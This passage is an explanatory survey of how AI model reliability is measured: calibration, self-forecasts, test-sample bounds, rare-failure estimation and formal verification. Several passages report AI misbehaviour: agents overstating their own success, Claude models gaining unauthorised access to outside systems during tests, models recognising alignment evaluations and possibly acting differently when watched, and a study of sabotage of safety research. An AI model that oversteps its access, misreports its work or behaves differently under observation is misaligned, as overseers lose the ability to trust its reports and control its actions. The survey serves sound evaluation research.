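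Interactive proofs can also certify a model's average performance. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a method in which a model's owner evaluates a large sample of answers and an auditor checks only a few of them. If the owner overstates accuracy on the sample by one percentage point, at least 1% of the results must be false. An auditor who checks 300 results at random then has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. This can support a claim about accuracy or calibration, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right.

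### Calibration

When no proof is available, a user may have to rely on the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The table shows results for an invented model that has answered 300 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 75% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

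The model is well calibrated at a stated confidence of 60% but overconfident at higher levels. Overall, its stated confidence averages 75%, but only 70% of its answers are right.

A model can be well calibrated without being able to identify its mistakes. If a model that is right 70% of the time stated 70% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help us decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

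*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Results were also encouraging when models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. These predictions worked well on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones.

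For multiple-choice questions, researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* points out that the model doesn't have direct access to these probabilities, although it may have an internal signal that correlates with them. A model with well-calibrated probabilities may therefore still describe its confidence inaccurately in words.

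### Forecasts of success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

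The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one task. A model gained $1 if it accepted and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and gained nothing if it declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. After eight contracts, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious without getting better at identifying which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence.

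More information didn't always help models predict their own success. On 500 longer software tasks, ten models estimated their chance of success after each of up to 70 actions. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing success from failure after submitting their answer than after their first action. By contrast, later judgements were usually slightly better in Kale's broader comparison. The results may differ because a software agent can spend dozens of steps building on an early mistake.

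Studies from 2026 found that newer agents also overestimate their own performance. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex had a success rate of 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. All three overestimated their chances of success, whether they made the estimate before or after the work. *AgentTime* (2026) compared agents' estimates of their scores on programming tasks with the results of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and their estimates had little relation to their actual scores on each task. The later GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes estimated its score in the mid-90s when the actual score was below 50%. On one task, two models recognised that their work had gone badly but still estimated scores of about 70%, when their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

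### Denying knowledge

Models can also underestimate what they know. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on US inflation and other economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. In one test, the model had to choose the right value from a short list. In another, it had to choose both a value and a statement that it knew the value or was guessing.

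GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly in the first test but claimed to know only 38% of the facts in the second. The 38% covers all 2,226 facts, while the 76% covers only the 1,340 left after the researchers excluded figures a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. By our calculation from their more detailed results, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of those 1,340.

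Some of its correct answers were also lucky guesses, since guessing would be right about 27% of the time. If GPT-5 knew some of the facts and guessed the rest at random, it would have to know about 67% of them to score 76%, which is still well above the 45% it claimed to know. Other evidence also suggests that it knew more than it claimed. Of the facts it claimed not to know, it answered about 75% correctly when they dated from before its knowledge cutoff and 33% when they were later.

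Its claims were still informative, because it was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a fact and 61% of the time when it didn't. But they depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy stayed almost the same.

In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) tested whether models can judge their own general ability by asking them to estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI. Recent models underestimated their scores, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself a score similar to the one the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave itself. Letting models use the web and write code to test their own abilities barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models finding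 their knowledge cutoff and inferring that they must be a model released after that date.

Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves may come more from descriptions of earlier models in their training data than from their own behaviour. This would explain why they underestimate themselves, but Variengien describes the experiments as quick, and they don't establish the cause.

### Why the errors point in different directions

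Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement. A model that always estimated its chance of success at 50% would appear overconfident on coding tasks it solves 27% of the time and underconfident on questions it answers correctly 76% of the time, even though its self-knowledge would be equally poor in both cases.

The results also depend on how models have to report their confidence. In the coding studies, models gave a probability or a score, while Qian and colleagues made them choose between knowing and guessing. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 70% confident about every fact but claims to know something only if it is at least 90% confident. It would be right 70% of the time and never claim to know anything. GPT-5's largest gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5%. It may have been able to recognise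 the right price among four options but not recall it to the cent, in which case "I do not know" is a reasonable description.

The model also has different evidence in the two tasks. A coding agent has to judge its work without seeing the hidden tests, and one missed fault can make a solution fail. In the test of economic facts, the right value was among the options.

But these differences don't explain everything, because models also err in opposite directions on the same task. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71% of the economic facts but was right on only 36% of the controlled questions, so it was overconfident where GPT-5 was underconfident. Variengien's question instead requires a model to compare itself with other models. A model could underestimate its rank and still be too confident that a particular piece of code works.

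A developer can correct a consistent bias using records of similar tasks. For the invented model in the calibration table, the developer would treat a stated confidence of 90% as 80%. The same method would lower the inflated scores in *AgentTime* on average. It couldn't identify which tasks had gone badly, because the agents' estimates contained little information about that.

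## Measuring failure rates, and the rare cases that averages miss

A developer can estimate how often an agent's tasks go badly by checking a random sample, even if the agent's own estimates don't reveal which ones did. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only a procedure that is right about every program, and the developer only has to run one system many times and count the failures. For the count to give a fair estimate, every run has to finish, the developer has to recognise failures, and the test inputs have to come from the same distribution as the system's real inputs.

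Recognising failures can itself be undecidable, for example if a coding agent's failures are defined as programs that break a specification on at least one possible input. The developer could instead count how often the code fails at least one of 50 fixed tests. That rate is easy to measure, but it may be lower than the share of programs that contain a bug.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its inputs, and a developer observes a share p̂ of failures in n independent tests. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the probability of an error of ε or more satisfies

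P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

If the developer wants the error to be below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05:

1. This means that e^(2nε²) must be at least 40.
2. Taking natural logarithms, 2nε² must be at least ln 40, or about 3.689.
3. With ε = 0.01, n must be at least 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400.

The required number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible inputs, so 18,400 tests are enough for the largest language model as well as for a tiny classifier. But making the margin of error ten times smaller requires 100 times as many tests. A random sample of 300 requests, the number in Gondil's refusal experiment, would give a margin of 7.8 percentage points.

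We can bound the failure rate more tightly when no test fails. If the failure rate is p, the chance that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This upper bound falls to 5% when pn is ln 20, or about 3. So after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". For 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives about 2.2%.

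However, 3,000 tests have only about a 0.3% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a million runs, even though a billion uses would produce about 1,000 such failures. To rule out that failure rate with the same confidence, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

Widely used models do reach this scale. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. They also show how much a small test can miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next token, but when they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

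### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling tests a model on inputs chosen to make failures more common, then weights the results to correct for that choice. Suppose a model fails on every request that contains a certain word and on no others, and one request in a million contains it. We could test the model on 1,000 requests, half of which contain the word. Such requests are 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The 500 failures then add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 tests gives the correct rate of one in a million.

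If p(x) is the probability of an input x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is right on average as long as the test could include every input that fails. But if the test rarely includes some important type of failure, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with others on three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The models had one, two or four layers and always output the most probable next token. The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code, and the "failure" was a particular next token. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000,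 which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They then allowed each of four methods only 65,536 runs:

- One importance sampling method makes a token more common in the inputs if it tends to raise the target's score.
- Another takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and spending most of its time where the target's score is high.
- A third method records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.
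- The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates how often the gap would close.

The two importance sampling methods were the most accurate. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The bell curve was barely better than the best constant guess.

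Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that use activations, because importance sampling has to find inputs that fail. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can estimate the probability of that hash as one in 2^256 by treating the outputs as random. A failure rate may therefore be easy to estimate even when the failures are hard to find or predict.

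Their scoring rule penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high. It gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't know those probabilities. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates.

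They also propose a method that approaches the failure in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target, generates variations of them, and repeats this until some produce it. If a tenth are kept at each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models. When underestimates were penalised much more, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

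All these tests used artificial inputs and a single output token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about are more likely to involve long responses or actions in the outside world.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing on each test query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method forecasts the highest such probability among many more queries than they test:

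1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, and convert it to the score −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the relationship between these scores and the logarithms of the shares.
4. Extend the line to smaller shares, such as one query in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the worst in 100,000. The developer would then expect 100,000 queries to include one that succeeds one time in ten, even though none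 of the 1,000 tested succeeds more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50.

| Quantity forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error using a bell curve |
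|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When the method used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. It underestimated the true value, which is the dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

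These forecasts mostly concerned the probability of one specific output, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their predictions of whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

The forecasts went no further than 1,000 times the number of test queries, because checking them at the scale of real use would have cost too much. They also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest.

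### Methods from 2026

Angell and colleagues estimate elicitation probabilities from fewer samples by adding a pattern to a model's activations that makes harmful responses more common. They sample from this altered model and use importance sampling to correct for the change. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights. A second model also has to judge which responses are harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimate.

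Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead alter the weights, training a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often while limiting how far it departs from the original. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they don't need examples of the event to start with. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

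Two other methods don't train a new model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics, but in a test on events with known probabilities, its sampling method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial responses that seem likely to end in the rare event.

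Yang and colleagues tested models no larger than about 2.6 billion parameters because they needed many samples to check their estimates. The best evidence about one-in-a-billion events therefore comes from models much smaller than the leading ones.

### When tests stop representing real use

A failure rate always applies to a particular distribution of inputs. If each input becomes at most ten times as common as in the test, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, for example from 0.1% to 1%. But if users start sending requests that could never have appeared in the test, such as requests involving a new tool, the test provides no upper bound on their failure rate. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past queries, but they didn't study what happens when the queries change.

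The choice of runs to count can also change the rate greatly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic found three among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four incidents of that severity, or one in 120 million. Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use, because all four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, where a configuration mistake had given the models access to the open internet.

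A user who wants the model to fail won't choose requests at random. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around the target model's safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% with the most effective rewording.

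Repeated attempts also help an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a failure, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one. An attacker can similarly search for cases in which an agent acts contrary to a forecast it can see.

A developer can also search for failures, but searching doesn't replace sampling. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

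A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, gives the same figure.

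Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure but considers in 96% of them that it might be in a test. If we trust only the other 120, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.5% on its failure rate, instead of 0.1%. Even that bound assumes that those 120 tests resemble real use. But the model may consider the possibility without changing what it does, or may consider it just as often in real use. We therefore can't infer from the 96% figure how far the measured failure rate is from the true one.

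Anthropic's own audits offer some evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

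*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory, and whether they could distinguish such a simulation from real use.

Wu and Hilton describe a different way to deal with a model that behaves well only in tests. A developer could define a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action under it. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. This would turn the problem of models recognising tests into one of estimating rare events, but the probabilities could be far smaller than any that researchers have estimated and checked.

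### Guarantees for every input in a region

Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that no input in a given region causes a failure. For example, it might prove that a network gives a photograph the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than 1%. Such a proof holds even if an attacker chooses the input or the network can detect that it is being tested.

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which units have positive inputs, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can check whether it fails anywhere in a region with flat sides. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N combinations of positive and non-positive inputs to check, so we can always decide whether a fixed network of this kind fails in such a region.

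However, checking every combination quickly becomes impossible. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete. Their verifier fixes a unit's state only when necessary, which avoids most combinations. They used it on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

Newer verifiers calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits for each unit over the whole region, and divide the problem into cases only when these limits are too loose. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, has included problems about an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The best tools solved some of them, but some of the problems allowed changes to only a few pixels. The competition's vision transformers had fewer than 100,000 parameters. Whether a verifier can solve a problem depends on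 the size of the region and the type of network as well as the number of parameters.

Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025) that no program can determine, for every transformer of a certain idealised kind, whether there is any input it accepts. They also showed that limiting the transformer's numerical precision can make the question decidable, although it remains extremely hard in the worst case. The undecidability result doesn't apply to deployed models, because they can take only finitely many inputs.

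Nobody appears to have proved that a leading language model has a broad safety property. Such a proof is difficult partly because the models are large and partly because it needs an exact definition of failure. Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could define buggy code as code that another model, given a fixed prompt, classifies as buggy. This definition is exact, but a proof based on it would guarantee only that the second model doesn't classify the code as buggy.

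### Is a low average enough?

Yang and colleagues argue that safe deployment depends on how often catastrophic events might happen, not on whether they are possible. A developer who knows the rate can decide whether the risk is tolerable and where to add human oversight. People accept small risks from aircraft and medicines on similar grounds. Demanding perfection could also divert effort from more common failures to ones that will never occur.

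Wu and Hilton argue for stronger guarantees when a behaviour would be unacceptable even once, because ordinary training can't be relied on to make it rare enough and a change in the inputs could make it much more common. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe in a billion uses. The failure rate then has to be below about one in 100 billion, and showing this with the rule of three would require 300 billion tests without a failure. Even if the average rate were that low, copies of a model share the same flaws, so one unusual event could make many of them fail together.

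The two sides disagree less when a simple safeguard can limit the damage. Suppose an agent can pay bills only through a separate program that caps spending at $1,000 per task. A developer may be able to prove that this short program enforces the cap, without proving anything about the agent. If the agent then makes a bad payment in at most 0.1% of tasks, the average loss is at most $1 per task, and the largest possible loss on any task is $1,000. Typical-case accuracy may then be enough.

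No such limit is available when the response itself is harmful, for example when it gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon. A filter might block most of these responses, but it would have its own failure rate, and an attacker could search for requests that get past both the model and the filter. A low average failure rate on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of safety.
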